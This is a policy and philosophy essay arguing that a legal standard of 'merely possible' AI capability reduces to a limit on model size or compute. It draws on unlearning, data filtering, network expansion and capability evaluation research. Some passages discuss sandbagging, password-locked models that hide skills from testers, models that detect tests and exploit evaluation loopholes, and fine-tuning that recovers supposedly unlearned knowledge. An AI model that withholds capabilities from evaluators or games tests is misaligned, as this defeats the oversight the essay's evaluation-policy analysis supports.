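# Merely Possible Capability as a Legal Standard for AI, and Why It Reduces to a Limit on Model Size or Compute

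## Capability thresholds and three ways of saying that a model has a capability

Merely possible capability is a standard that a law or treaty could use to decide whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model has a dangerous ability, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. A model meets the standard if some further training could give it the ability, even if it shows no trace of the ability today and no matter how much the training would cost. Such rules rely on a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards, inform a regulator or give up the model. A law that bans possessing a model "with" some capability does not specify which standard applies. The standard determines how many models the law covers and whether an owner could ever show that a model is not covered.

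### What training changes, and what it costs

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped to produce, defines a model's parameters as the numbers that it learns from data and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Most parameters are weights, the strengths of the connections, and people in the field often use the two words interchangeably. A model's size is its number of parameters. Size alone doesn't make a model capable, since a network with 70 billion random parameters produces noise.

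Training sets those numbers. A computer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Large models take around 10^25 FLOP, or ten million billion billion operations.

Most of this goes into one long initial run. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means they continue training it on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the same parameters by much the same method, but with far less arithmetic. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that it typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. No natural boundary separates a heavy fine-tuning run from a light second training,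 which matters when a rule has to state how much further training counts.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can already do. A model that fails a bare question may succeed when the tester words the question better, supplies a calculator or web browser, allows more computing time for the answer, or lightly fine-tunes the model on similar problems. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites work by METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, on tasks in which a model uses software tools over many steps. On some of these tasks, METR found that differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between versions of the model did. A claim about what a model can do therefore describes little more than one test set-up unless it includes an account of the elicitation.

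A model's measured capability also depends on the scoring rule. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records the use of "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, in weapons-related tests. With no change to its parameters, a model that solves a task on one attempt in five scores 20% on single attempts and, if the attempts are independent, about 67% on pass@5 (1 − 0.8^5).

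### Why a prohibition needs a test

A ban on a capability is stricter than most thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reserves "capability threshold" for a level of ability considered together with the safeguards around it, and uses "red line" for an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, though according to the paper neither definition is universally accepted. A law that forbids models with a dangerous capability sets a red line in this sense. The 166 experts surveyed in autumn 2024 generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold and that governments should be able to enforce thresholds.

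Companies have accepted a similar condition. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) quotes the line that followed: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." In practice, a developer names the capabilities of concern before checking the model for them. One example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, is the ability to help people with basic technical training create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

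Checking whether a model has a capability is hard because an ability is a fact about what would happen under certain conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from philosophy, on which a system has the capability to do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". By this definition, a model can have a capability without displaying it, just as a pianist keeps the ability to play while asleep. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes the claim that a capability is completely absent from the claims that it is partially or robustly present. It also describes a more mechanical view, on which a model can do addition if any circuit inside it can add, whether or not that circuit ever becomes active.

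These accounts disagree about how closely one must examine a model to find a capability, but they all concern the model's current parameters. Merely possible capability concerns parameters the model does not have yet.

### Three standards applied to one model

Suppose a developer has trained Model M, which has 70 billion parameters, using 10^25 FLOP. Capability C is some ability that a law forbids. The smallest model known to show C has 30 billion parameters and took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That FLOP figure serves as the from-scratch compute for C, meaning the compute needed to train a model to have C without starting from an existing model. Testers have tested M for C several times, and M has never shown it.

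A law could rest on demonstrated capability, meaning a capability the model has shown in a test or in use. M has not shown C, so M is lawful under this standard. This verdict is easy to reach and to explain to a court. But it could change next week if a more skilful tester got C out of M, even with M's parameters unchanged. The standard also gives developers a reason to test less, because the fewer tests a developer runs, the fewer capabilities its models demonstrate.

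A law could instead cover reasonably elicitable capability, meaning whatever a stated or reasonable amount of effort would bring out. The closest existing standard is probably in the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Its signatories must test with state-of-the-art elicitation and at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario under study. The aim is to measure the abilities that "can likely be attained", whereas the widest standard does not require that attaining them be likely.

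Whether M has C in this sense depends on how much effort is allowed, and nobody knows the answer until someone makes that effort. Suppose the law sets the budget at 1% of M's training compute, or 10^23 FLOP, which is one-fortieth of the compute needed to develop C from scratch. If a competent team brings out C within that budget, M is unlawful. If good teams keep failing, M is probably lawful at that budget, though a larger one might change the answer.

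Under the standard of merely possible capability, the failed tests are irrelevant. M has C in this sense if any training, with no limit on effort, could produce C in M. A model with fewer than half as many parameters as M already shows C, so M almost certainly meets the standard, provided that a larger model can learn whatever a smaller one has learned. That assumption needs its own defence. If it holds, M has been unlawful since the day its developer finished training it.

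So the same 70 billion weights are lawful, undetermined or unlawful, depending on a phrase in the statute. Let E be an amount of effort, in compute, staff time and data. A model M has capability C at effort E if some procedure that uses no more than E would leave M passing the test for C. Reasonably elicitable capability fixes E at a finite amount, and merely possible capability removes the limit. Demonstrated capability depends on whether anyone has already carried out such a procedure. Raising E can add models to the forbidden class but never remove one, so merely possible capability covers everything that the narrower standards cover. A demonstrated capability may not be reasonably elicitable, for example if a laboratory gets C out of M by using ten times the legal limit on effort.

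### Why anyone would want the widest standard

There are decent reasons for the widest standard, starting with the weakness of tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), success depends so heavily on the examples chosen and the wording of the task that it is hard to be sure a capability is absent. A year later Bengio and colleagues added that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Some developers already act on this kind of doubt. In 2025 several released models with extra safeguards, without proof of danger, because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons.

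Models also improve after training. Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques for improving trained models, such as teaching a model to use a browser or having it produce many answers and choosing the best. To compare the techniques, they converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the extra training compute that would have raised performance by the same amount. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. A technique with a fivefold gain would let Model M perform, on the relevant benchmark, like a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The review included no new experiments, and a gain on a benchmark is weak evidence about any particular dangerous ability. Still, the claim that models improve after training is well supported. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly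 come from work done after the initial training. The results of a test on release day will therefore soon be out of date. If the developer has published the model's parameters, it cannot recall them when somebody finds a better technique.

A rule limited to demonstrated capability also takes effect only after someone has seen a model do the dangerous thing. That would be fine for a fault in a spreadsheet program, but it may be too late for help with a pathogen, because the demonstration could be the attack. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that defences against severe weapons and cyber risks can take a long time to prepare, so developers and regulators need their thresholds before the hazard appears. Raman and colleagues want policies that prevent intolerable outcomes from occurring, and they would accept "good, not perfect" thresholds that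 err on the side of safety.

These reasons make a strong case against relying on demonstrated capability alone. They make a weaker case for removing every limit on effort, since a legislator can address each of them by requiring a safety margin. Signatories of the EU code must already leave a margin for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. Someone who still prefers the unlimited version would probably reply that a margin is a guess, and that a determined state can always outspend it. This objection has some force in a treaty between rivals. If each side fears what the other could do with a stockpile of trained models and a national computing budget, a limit based on a criminal gang's resources will not reassure either of them.

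On the other hand, Bengio and colleagues treat acting too early as a real problem, because policymakers who act before the evidence is in may entrench measures that do not work. The widest standard applies as early as a capability rule can, because it applies before the ability exists.

### The argument to be examined

The case against merely possible capability as a legal standard consists of three claims. First, almost every large model qualifies, including models that nobody regards as dangerous. Second, no developer or state could prove that a given model lacks the capability in this sense. Third, the rule therefore works in practice as a limit on parameter count or training compute, even though it is written in terms of capabilities. If that is right, a legislature that adopted the standard would get something close to a compute threshold. The EU's AI Act already contains a threshold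 of this kind, but most of the experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey did not want one as the sole test of unacceptable risk, because compute is only an easily measured proxy for what matters. The claims can also fail separately. If almost every large model qualified but some developers could prove an exemption, the rule would be a rebuttable presumption against large models, which is much easier to defend than a flat limit on size.

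## What it means that some training could produce a capability

All three claims depend on the phrase "some training could produce". Under the standard, model M has capability C if there is a training procedure T such that M does C after T. Logicians call this an existential statement, and one such procedure, however odd, is enough to make it true.

Reasonably elicitable capability adds the effort limit E, so the two standards differ in which procedures they count. A drafter who writes only "capable of C after training" hasn't specified which procedures count, and fixing one gap in that phrase tends to leave others.

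### What the wording leaves open

Compute is the first gap people notice. T might take an afternoon on one machine or a year in every data centre in a country. T also needs examples to learn from, and a cap on compute does not limit those. They might be text that anyone can download, a state's classified archive, or expert demonstrations that nobody has written yet. Some efforts are therefore hard to rank. A gang with a stolen archive and little compute may succeed where a company with a huge cluster and only public text fails, or the other way round. E is made up of several quantities, and a law would need to limit each one.

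The claim that "there is" a training procedure that makes M do C has two readings. In the mathematical sense, a procedure exists if some sequence of adjustments would take M's 70 billion numbers to a setting at which M does C, even if no living engineer could find the sequence. In the practical sense, it exists only if some team has the time and skill to carry it out. A court would probably prefer the practical reading, but it would then have to pick the team. The answer would differ for the developer's own staff, the best laboratory in the world and a typical criminal group.

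Whether M has C also depends on whether T can be a method invented after the test. Suppose testers try every method known in 2026 to bring C out of M and fail, but in 2033 someone succeeds with the same data and compute because training methods have improved. If T can be a future method, M had C all along and the testers missed it. If T must be known on the date of the test, M lacked C in 2026 and acquired it later without changing. Both readings are coherent. A cut-off date at least gives owners a verdict they can act on, though better methods may later overturn it.

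The most consequential gap in the wording is that it does not prevent T from destroying what M has learned. T could replace every parameter with a random number and then train the resulting network on whatever would teach it C. Only the number of M's parameters and the way they connect would survive the first step, so any other model of the same design would serve equally well as a starting point. The unlimited version of the standard reaches so far because its verdict does not depend on M's trained weights.

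A requirement that M keep its other abilities would not, on its own, exclude a T that in effect replaces M. A long enough T could wipe M, train it back to its old level and teach it C along the way, and the resulting model would meet the requirement. Only a limit on effort, or on how far T may move the parameters, prevents this.

It is also doubtful whether the trained model is still M. Researchers usually identify a language model by its design and parameters, and by that convention fine-tuning M produces a different model, M*, which is the one that has C. Saying that M "has" C is then shorthand for saying that someone could make a model that has C by starting from M. A regulator may have good reasons to control starting points, as regulators do with chemical precursors. But that policy differs from controlling models that can do harm without further training, and using "has" for both makes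 the difference easy to miss.

### Drawing out and teaching

Aristotle faced a version of this problem in *On the Soul* (book II, chapter 5). A person who has never studied grammar is a potential knower of it because human beings can learn grammar, but he has to change through instruction before he knows any. A person who has studied grammar but is thinking about something else is a potential knower in a different way, because he can turn his mind to it whenever he likes if nothing external prevents him. Someone who is using the knowledge now, recognising a particular letter as an A, knows in the fullest sense.

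A model that would do C if the tester worded the question better resembles Aristotle's grammarian, while one that needs further training to acquire C resembles his pupil. Merely possible capability covers both without distinguishing them. It also covers a network whose parameters T has wiped. The pupil learns grammar with the mind he already has and is the same man afterwards, but the wiped network has kept nothing comparable.

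Aristotle's cases are more clear-cut than any in machine learning, where a model may have partly learned something and a little training may both revive and extend it. Modern philosophy offers a more precise tool, the conditional analysis of ability, on which someone is able to do a thing if she would do it were she to try. This analysis goes back at least to the British philosopher G. E. Moore in the early 20th century, and the definition of a capability as reliable success when the system "tries" descends from it.

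Applying this to a language model requires a sense of "trying" that doesn't presuppose intentions. Philosophers who work on machine learning have proposed that a model tries to add when adding is the best explanation of its output. A tester can check this by asking a model for the sum of 41 and 18. If the model answers 59 because it is adding, its answer should change when the question becomes 42 and 18, and stay the same when the tester asks for 18 more than 41. If the prompt had said "reply 59 whatever I ask", the answer would be right but wouldn't change with the numbers, so it shouldn't count as evidence of arithmetic.

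On this account, M is able to do C if there are some background conditions under which M succeeds reliably, over a range of questions, whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at C. The background conditions include the wording of the prompt, the tools available and the method of choosing each next word. The word "reliably" excludes success by luck. A program that picks words at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has some chance of producing any text, including instructions for anything, but it has no meaningful abilities, because its chance of producing one particular 20-word sentence is about 1 in 10^94.

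The philosophers' account and the standard of merely possible capability are easy to confuse because both start with "there is". Under the philosophers' account, M can do C if there are conditions B in which M does C. Under the widest legal standard, M can do C if there is a training procedure T, and there are conditions B, such that M does C in B after T. The philosophers' account lets everything vary except M's parameters, but the legal standard lets those vary too, and with them everything M has learned.

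In the philosophers' account, fine-tuning can still be evidence of what a model could already do. If a tiny amount of further training, relative to the original run, makes M do C reliably, then M could probably do C already, since so little training is unlikely to have taught it. The inference weakens as the amount of training grows, but there is no sharp point at which it fails, just as there is no sharp point at which fine-tuning becomes a second training run.

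The account also separates a model from the product built around it. Suppose a company offers M through a website with a perfect filter that blocks every dangerous answer. Customers cannot get C from the site, but M can still do C, and anyone who stole the weights could find that out. A law about services and a law about possessing models would therefore treat the company differently.

### Putting numbers on the difference

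*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems and an automatic check rewards correct answers. The paper defines capability by the probability that a model, with its current parameters, solves a given task within a fixed computing budget. If that probability is below a cut-off close to zero, the paper counts the task as statistically impossible for the model. If it is above a higher cut-off, the model can do the task reliably rather than by a lucky guess. Between the two cut-offs, results vary widely from one attempt to the next, and the paper places the frontier of the model's learning there.

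If M solves a task one time in 1,000, a tester who runs 5,000 attempts has about a 99% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.999^5000). Training can reward those successes and make them more common, which is naturally called sharpening. If the rate is one in a trillion, no realistic number of attempts will produce a success to reward, so somebody has to supply demonstrations of the task. Those demonstrations may teach M the task, or they may bring out an ability it already has but almost never shows. The success rate could be the same in either case, so it isn't enough to determine which is happening.

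Contributors to an online forum on AI alignment proposed two definitions while discussing sandbagging, which here means that a model performs below its ability, whether or not on purpose. One contributor suggested that a model is "capable of doing X" if it would start doing X after fine-tuning on a small, reasonable set of demonstrations, say at most 1,000, written by people who know how to do the task but don't tailor each example to this particular model. The second definition, "you can get it to do X", applies if people could get the model to do X by any means, given a large budget for research and compute. The contributor suggested a budget of 1% of the cost of the initial training run.

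Model M's 1% budget is far more compute than training on the 1,000 demonstrations would take. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one), or 4.2 × 10^11 operations per token for M. If each demonstration is 1,000 tokens long and the developer runs through the set ten times, the total is about 4 × 10^18 FLOP. The 1% budget of 10^23 FLOP is about 24,000 times as much, enough to train on about 240 billion tokens. A specialist literature of 100,000 papers, at 10,000 tokens each, comes to one billion tokens, so the developer could train M on all of it more than 200 times.

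A budget of 1% is large enough to teach a model a good deal, and the contributor accepted this. Such a run might well give a model abilities that it could not have used beforehand, even at full effort. The budget was made this large to avoid the opposite error of concluding that a model lacks a capability because a low-effort attempt failed. Low-effort attempts often fail for reasons unrelated to the model, and if one fails today but succeeds in ten years with better technique, the first failure shows very little about what the model could do.

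The compute needed also becomes excessive when there are many capabilities to check. If a regulator had a list of 1,000 and each needed its own attempt using 1% of the original training compute, the testing would use ten times as much compute as the original training, or 10^26 FLOP for Model M. The contributor hoped that training a model to stop sandbagging on ten kinds of task might also stop it on the rest, though nobody in the exchange claimed to know this.

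In a hypothetical from the same discussion, a developer spends $100 million on a model's initial training and $1,000 on fine-tuning it for some task, and it reaches 50% accuracy. Another $1 million of fine-tuning takes it to 95%. The developer can certainly get the model to do the task, because $1 million is exactly 1% of the original cost. It is unclear from these facts whether the model was capable of the task beforehand. But if a second team reached 95% for $1,000 by choosing better examples, then the model was probably capable all along and the first team's data were poor. The narrow definition therefore also includes a "there is" condition, because a model meets it if there is some reasonable set of demonstrations that would work, even if nobody has written that set.

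A limit on the number of examples works better for broad skills than for short secrets. A thousand demonstrations of 1,000 tokens each, about eight novels' worth of text, won't teach a model organic chemistry, but they would easily teach it a list of 500 facts it had never seen. If C consisted of knowing those facts, fine-tuning would have added C while appearing to reveal that the model already had it.

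### Experiments that separate the two

Researchers who study unlearning have found a way around that problem. Unlearning methods aim to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, but a model that no longer answers questions on a topic may have lost the information or may only have become worse at retrieving it. To find out which, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had an attacker fine-tune the model on some of the facts that a method should have removed. The attacker then checked whether the model could answer questions about other facts of the same kind, chosen so that nobody could guess them from the first set.

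Learning 80 people's birthdays doesn't help you work out 20 other people's. If a model is trained on the 80 and then answers correctly about the 20, its weights must already have contained those 20 birthdays, and the training only made them accessible again.

This fine-tuning recovered 88% of the models' pre-unlearning accuracy on information learned in their initial training. At that rate, a model that had answered 70% of the held-out questions correctly would get back to about 62%. The unlearning methods had mostly hidden the knowledge. Deeb and Roger also suggest that researchers can overestimate these methods by testing them on new facts inserted through fine-tuning. Knowledge from the initial run appears to be harder to remove, and most of a model's hazardous knowledge would come from that run.

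This is probably the best evidence that "the model doesn't do C" and "the model doesn't contain what C requires" are separate claims that an experiment can tell apart. The method works for facts because one fact doesn't imply another, but skills generalise. If a model practises on 80 addition problems and then solves 20 others, it may have known addition beforehand or it may have just learned it. This limit matters for law because most of the dangerous capabilities that legislators worry about, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work, combine facts with skills, and the 80-and-20 design can't clearly show whether the model already had the skills.

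Later work on unlearning makes the same distinction. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that compares thirteen unlearning methods in models acting as agents, sorts them into two families. Weight-based methods change the parameters. They rely on the assumption that a model's answers to a set of held-out questions are a good enough indicator of the knowledge that remains, which the 88% figure puts in doubt, and they can badly damage the model's general abilities. Inference-time methods leave the parameters unchanged and act while the model is running, for example by altering the input or filtering the output. These preserve general ability, but according to *K-Bench* they may suppress what users see while leaving the underlying representation intact. Under a law about possession, it is hard to see why an inference-time method should matter, because a person who holds the weights also holds the knowledge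 and need not run the method.

A developer can also keep hazardous material out of the initial training run, so that there is nothing to remove later. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues for this approach with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and claims that filtering the training data builds "tamper-resistant" safeguards into a model. Such safeguards withstand only some amount of alteration to the weights, so the claim leaves open the possibility that enough further training could teach the missing material.

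The birthday example suggests that filtering training data should be harder to undo than unlearning. If a model never saw 20 of the birthdays, training it on the other 80 cannot teach it those 20. Somebody has to find and supply the missing facts, which takes effort beyond running computers. But filters miss some material, and a capable model may work out some of what they removed from the ordinary science they let through. A filtered model may also be able to use information its weights lack if it has a web browser or the right textbook in its prompt. Elicitation is usually understood to allow tools, so this would count as drawing a capability out of the model even though the knowledge came from elsewhere.

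### Three hard cases, and one more

The hardest cases for these definitions are an untrained network, a model trained on filtered data and a model that withholds a skill. An unlearned model belongs with them because its behavior resembles the filtered model's, while its internals resemble the withholding model's. The table applies each definition to a 70-billion-parameter model in each of these four conditions. The answers in the final column assume, as before, that a larger network can learn whatever a smaller one has learned.

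| Condition of the model | Demonstrated | 1,000 demonstrations | 10^23 FLOP of further training | Some training, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with random parameters | No | No | Almost certainly not | Yes |
| Trained on filtered data | No | Probably not | Depends on the data allowed | Yes |
| Trained in full, then unlearned | No | Probably | Very likely | Yes |
| Has the skill and withholds it | Not until someone gets it out | Very likely | Very likely | Yes |

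Any ability the untrained network might have would come from T. The budget in the fourth column is one-fortieth of the compute needed to reach C from scratch, so reaching C within that budget would require much more efficient training methods. But if T has no limit, the network counts as having C today, and so does a file of random numbers of the right length, once someone specifies an architecture that uses them as weights.

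Setting the budget as a share of past training also causes problems at both extremes. With a 1% share, an untrained network would get no budget, while a model that took 4 × 10^26 FLOP to train would get 4 × 10^24, which is enough to train the smallest C-capable model from scratch. For a model of that size, the 1% definition no longer separates drawing out a capability from teaching it, and the budget would have to be based on something other than the model's own training history.

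What training could produce in the filtered model depends on the data T may use. If T may use only general text, 10^23 FLOP may achieve little. If it may use the documents the developer filtered out, a budget of 240 billion tokens is enough to go through them many times. A statute that limits compute but not data would therefore give filtering little credit, which seems unfortunate because filtering is one of the few measures that changes what is in the weights.

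The narrowest standard, demonstrated capability, does worst on a model that withholds an ability. Researchers have built such models by training them to imitate a weaker model unless a password appears in the prompt. Anyone who tests one without the password sees the weaker model's performance, so the owner could truthfully report that no test had found C. The conditional analysis gives the verdict most people would want, which is that the model has the ability because it would succeed if it tried.

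Demonstrations should work well against a model like that, because the skill is already in the weights and training only has to bring it out. But people can only demonstrate tasks they know how to do. Suppose C is breaking into a computer that no human has managed to break into. Testers could recognise a success immediately, but they couldn't write down an example of one, and rewarding successes doesn't help if the model never produces any. The model still has C under the 1,000-example definition, because the examples may be hypothetical. The definition is correct here, but testers can't use it. For models that have goals and might resist training, the forum contributor added a variant that counts a model as capable of X if it would do X whenever doing so served its goals. This variant captures the idea better but is, if anything, harder to test.

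In the withholding case, safety training might be so thorough that no prompt or tool ever gets M to attempt C. The conditional analysis still implies that M has C, since M would succeed if it tried. That sounds wrong, just as it sounds wrong to say that a man with a crippling fear of snakes is able to pick one up because he would manage it if he tried. Philosophers have known of such cases for decades, and one repair is to require that some course of action open to the agent would lead to success. For a text model, an action is open to the extent that the model has a real probability of producing it, so after perfect safety training M would lack C until somebody fine-tuned it again. Lawyers drafting a rule on elicitable capability would have to choose between these analyses, because the choice determines whether safety training can make a model lawful. Under the standard of merely possible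 capability, safety training makes no difference, because M has C both before and after it.

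## Why almost every large model meets the standard

Training with no limit on effort can change all of M's parameters, so neither safety training nor anything else M has learned affects whether it meets the standard. A larger network can compute whatever a smaller network of the same design computes, because it can contain the smaller one and leave the rest of its parameters unused. If both claims are right, M meets the standard whenever it is at least as large as the smallest network of its design that can do C.

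Let N(C) be the number of parameters in the smallest network of a given design that some training could give capability C. A model of that design meets the standard exactly when it has at least N(C) parameters. A smaller model fails by the definition of N(C), and a model of that size or larger can contain the smallest network. Although the statute is written in terms of a capability, the verdict depends only on the model's parameter count, so a ban on models with N(C) or more parameters would forbid the same models.

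Nobody knows N(C), but in the running example the smallest model known to have shown C has 30 billion parameters, so N(C) is at most 30 billion. M has 70 billion, so it qualifies. So does an untrained network of M's size, and so does a network of that size and design trained only on weather records, as long as its inputs and outputs can encode text. A model with 7 billion parameters has not been shown to qualify, because nobody has seen a network that small do C, but N(C) could be 7 billion or less.

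### How a large network holds a small one

A layer of a network multiplies a list of numbers by a grid of weights. If a layer has weights 1 and 2 in its first row and 3 and 4 in its second, the input (5, 6) produces 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 and 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39. A wider layer with three inputs and three outputs can keep these four weights and have zeros as the first two weights of its third row. If its input is (5, 6, 0), it produces (17, 39, 0). Its other three weights can have any value, because each multiplies the zero in the input.

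*Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) describes this scheme for transformers, the design behind almost all current language models. *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures* (2023) proves a similar result in which some of the new weights are again free. Adding depth is simpler, because each layer of a transformer computes an adjustment and adds it to the numbers passing through. If the last grid of weights in an extra layer is all zeros, its adjustment is zero and the numbers don't change.

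*LEMON* (2023) goes from single layers to a whole network by defining a lossless expansion. An enlarged layer is lossless if, given an enlarged copy of the old input, it returns an enlarged copy of the old output. If every layer is lossless, each layer receives an enlarged copy of its old input from the layer before, so the large network gives the same answers as the small one.

Transformers also rescale the numbers between layers, and padding with zeros can change the result. Layer normalisation, a common method, subtracts the list's average and divides by its spread, so (1, 3) becomes (−1, 1). Padding the list to (1, 3, 0, 0) changes both the average and the spread, so the first two numbers become 0 and about 1.63. *Masked Structural Growth for 2x Faster Language Model Pre-training* (2023) proves that most earlier methods of enlarging a network don't preserve its output exactly at this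 step, or when they add layers.

The argument needs only one working arrangement, though, and there are several. *Staged Training for Transformer Language Models* (2022) repeats the list instead of padding it with zeros. The list (1, 3, 1, 3) has the same average and spread as (1, 3), so normalisation gives the right numbers. Repeating the list doubles the network's width and roughly quadruples its parameters, so a network with 30 billion parameters would grow to about 120 billion, more than M has. M would need a different arrangement. If M is as wide as the smaller model and has more layers, the extra layers can be left idle. If M is wider, padding with zeros still works with root-mean-square normalisation, which many recent models use. This method doesn't subtract the average, so padding (1, 3) to four places only multiplies both results by √2, which a learned scale at that point in the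 network can undo.

A network with more parameters than another can't necessarily contain it. A network with 70 billion parameters in 40 wide layers, for example, has no obvious way to contain one with 30 billion parameters in 60 narrow layers. A strict version of the rule would need a separate N(C) for every shape and design, which no regulator is likely to work out.

There is some evidence that design matters less than this suggests, at least for storing facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models of three published designs on invented biographies and measured how much each could store. After enough repetition, all three stored close to the same amount per parameter, even without one of the main components. With a tenth of the repetition, the best design stored about 1.3 times as much as the worst. They found a similar loss in mixture-of-experts models,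 which use only a fraction of their parameters for each word (8.8% in one test). M is more than twice the size of the smallest model known to do C, so a loss of this size doesn't exempt it from the standard. It is less clear whether skills behave like facts in this respect.

The statute also leaves open whether "some training" includes enlarging the model, as researchers do when they start training with a small model and make it bigger partway through. If it does, the 7-billion-parameter model qualifies today, because its owner could add idle parameters until it had 30 billion and then train it. Every model would then qualify, and the standard would no longer distinguish between models. The argument therefore leads to a parameter limit only if the law holds the model's size and design fixed. Most people would probably read it that way, but a careful drafter would state it explicitly.

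### Whether training would find the right setting

A network may be able to represent a skill that training never finds. The standard example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones. Parity is highly sensitive because flipping any digit changes the answer. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) shows that functions this sensitive occupy a vanishingly small region of a transformer's possible parameter settings, which a random starting point is very likely to miss. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) had already proved that, when inputs are long, a slight change to such settings usually gives a much less sensitive function.

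*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) gives a starker case using tree tensor networks, a simpler relative of neural networks. A tree of n − 1 small, identical parts computes the parity of n digits exactly. From a half-learned state, there is a path along which the error falls all the way, but it is so flat at the start that the improvement appears only at order n/2 or higher in the distance moved. With 100 digits, moving a tenth of a unit along the path would reduce the error by an amount on the scale of 0.1^50, far too small to detect in any practical training run.

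The smallest network that can represent C may therefore be much smaller than the smallest one that can be trained to do it, and the standard concerns the second. M still meets the standard, because training has already produced a 30-billion-parameter model that does C, and that run can be repeated within M. Someone could give 30 billion of M's parameters the same random starting values, hold the other 40 billion at values that keep them idle, and train on the same data in the same order. The idle parameters would not affect the run, so M would end up with C. M's owner may not have the original data or recipe, but the standard requires only that the procedure exist.

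In practice, a developer would train all 70 billion parameters. Larger networks usually learn at least as much from the same data, although researchers have found tasks on which bigger models did worse. The artificial procedure removes any doubt about whether M could reach the capability.

Whether a model learns parity also depends on the training procedure. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) explains that direct training fails because the signal at each training step is exponentially small and gets lost in noise. A model can learn the task efficiently if it is trained to work through intermediate steps. With eight digits, it finds the parity of each of four pairs, then combines the four results into two and the two into one, which makes seven easy problems. Someone who had tried only direct training might reasonably have concluded that the network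 could not learn parity.

### Replacing the weights

A critic could accept all of this and still argue that wiping and retraining a network has nothing to do with M, just as a cookbook doesn't contain instructions for a bomb merely because its pages have room for them.

As a point about ordinary language this is surely right, but it is a criticism of the standard and leaves the argument intact.

Excluding any training that erases the weights would do little on its own to fix the problem, because ordinary training could produce the same result without erasing anything. Suppose a developer continued training M, as it stands, on the data that gave the smaller model C. Each step would adjust nearly all the parameters slightly, just as each step of M's original training did. After 4 × 10^24 FLOP, two-fifths of the compute used in M's original training, M would very probably do C, and it might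 have kept much of its earlier knowledge. It would be hard to describe this as anything other than training M.

A drafter who wants to exclude it has to limit the effort, and the rule then becomes a version of reasonably elicitable capability.

### The least compute that brings M to C

A second argument for the conclusion uses compute, and it also shows when M's learned weights matter. Let D(M, C) be the least compute with which any procedure could bring M to C, and let S(C) be the compute needed to reach C from scratch, 4 × 10^24 FLOP in the example. If M is large enough to hold the smaller model, D(M, C) is never more than S(C), because a developer can always discard M's learned weights and repeat the smaller model's training run. The difference, S(C) − D(M, C), is the compute saved by starting from M.

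Suppose D(M, C) is 5 × 10^22 FLOP, an invented figure for a model that has already learned most of what C requires. Starting from M then saves its owner almost 99% of the compute needed to reach C from scratch. The table shows whether each of three models meets the standard as the law allows more effort.

| Model | Limit of 10^22 FLOP | Limit of 10^23 FLOP | Limit of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or no limit |
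|---|---|---|---|
| M, 70 billion parameters | Outside the standard | Meets it | Meets it |
| Untrained, 70 billion parameters | Outside | Outside | Meets it |
| Trained, 7 billion parameters | Nobody has shown that it does | Nobody has shown that it does | Nobody has shown that it does |

M and a blank network get different results only if the limit is between 5 × 10^22 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Under a lower limit neither qualifies, and from 4 × 10^24 FLOP upwards both do. The widest standard has no limit, so both qualify and M's head start makes no difference.

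In that range, owning a trained model also stops mattering. At two bytes per parameter, an untrained 70-billion-parameter network is a 140-gigabyte file of random numbers that anyone with a decent computer can make. The people who can produce C are those with access to 4 × 10^24 FLOP and the data and skill to use it. M's developer has already used two and a half times that much compute, so it could have trained the smaller model instead. A law meant to identify who could bring about C with enough effort would have to measure access to computing power, because M's weights would be of very little help.

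### A minimum that keeps falling

The 30-billion figure will fall, because developers keep getting the same performance from smaller models. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how fast this happens. They trained a series of small reference models and fitted a curve that predicts a benchmark score from the number of parameters. They then used the curve to find any model's effective size, which is the number of parameters the reference design would need to get the same score. A model's density is its effective size divided by its real size, so a 10-billion-parameter model that scores like a 20-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

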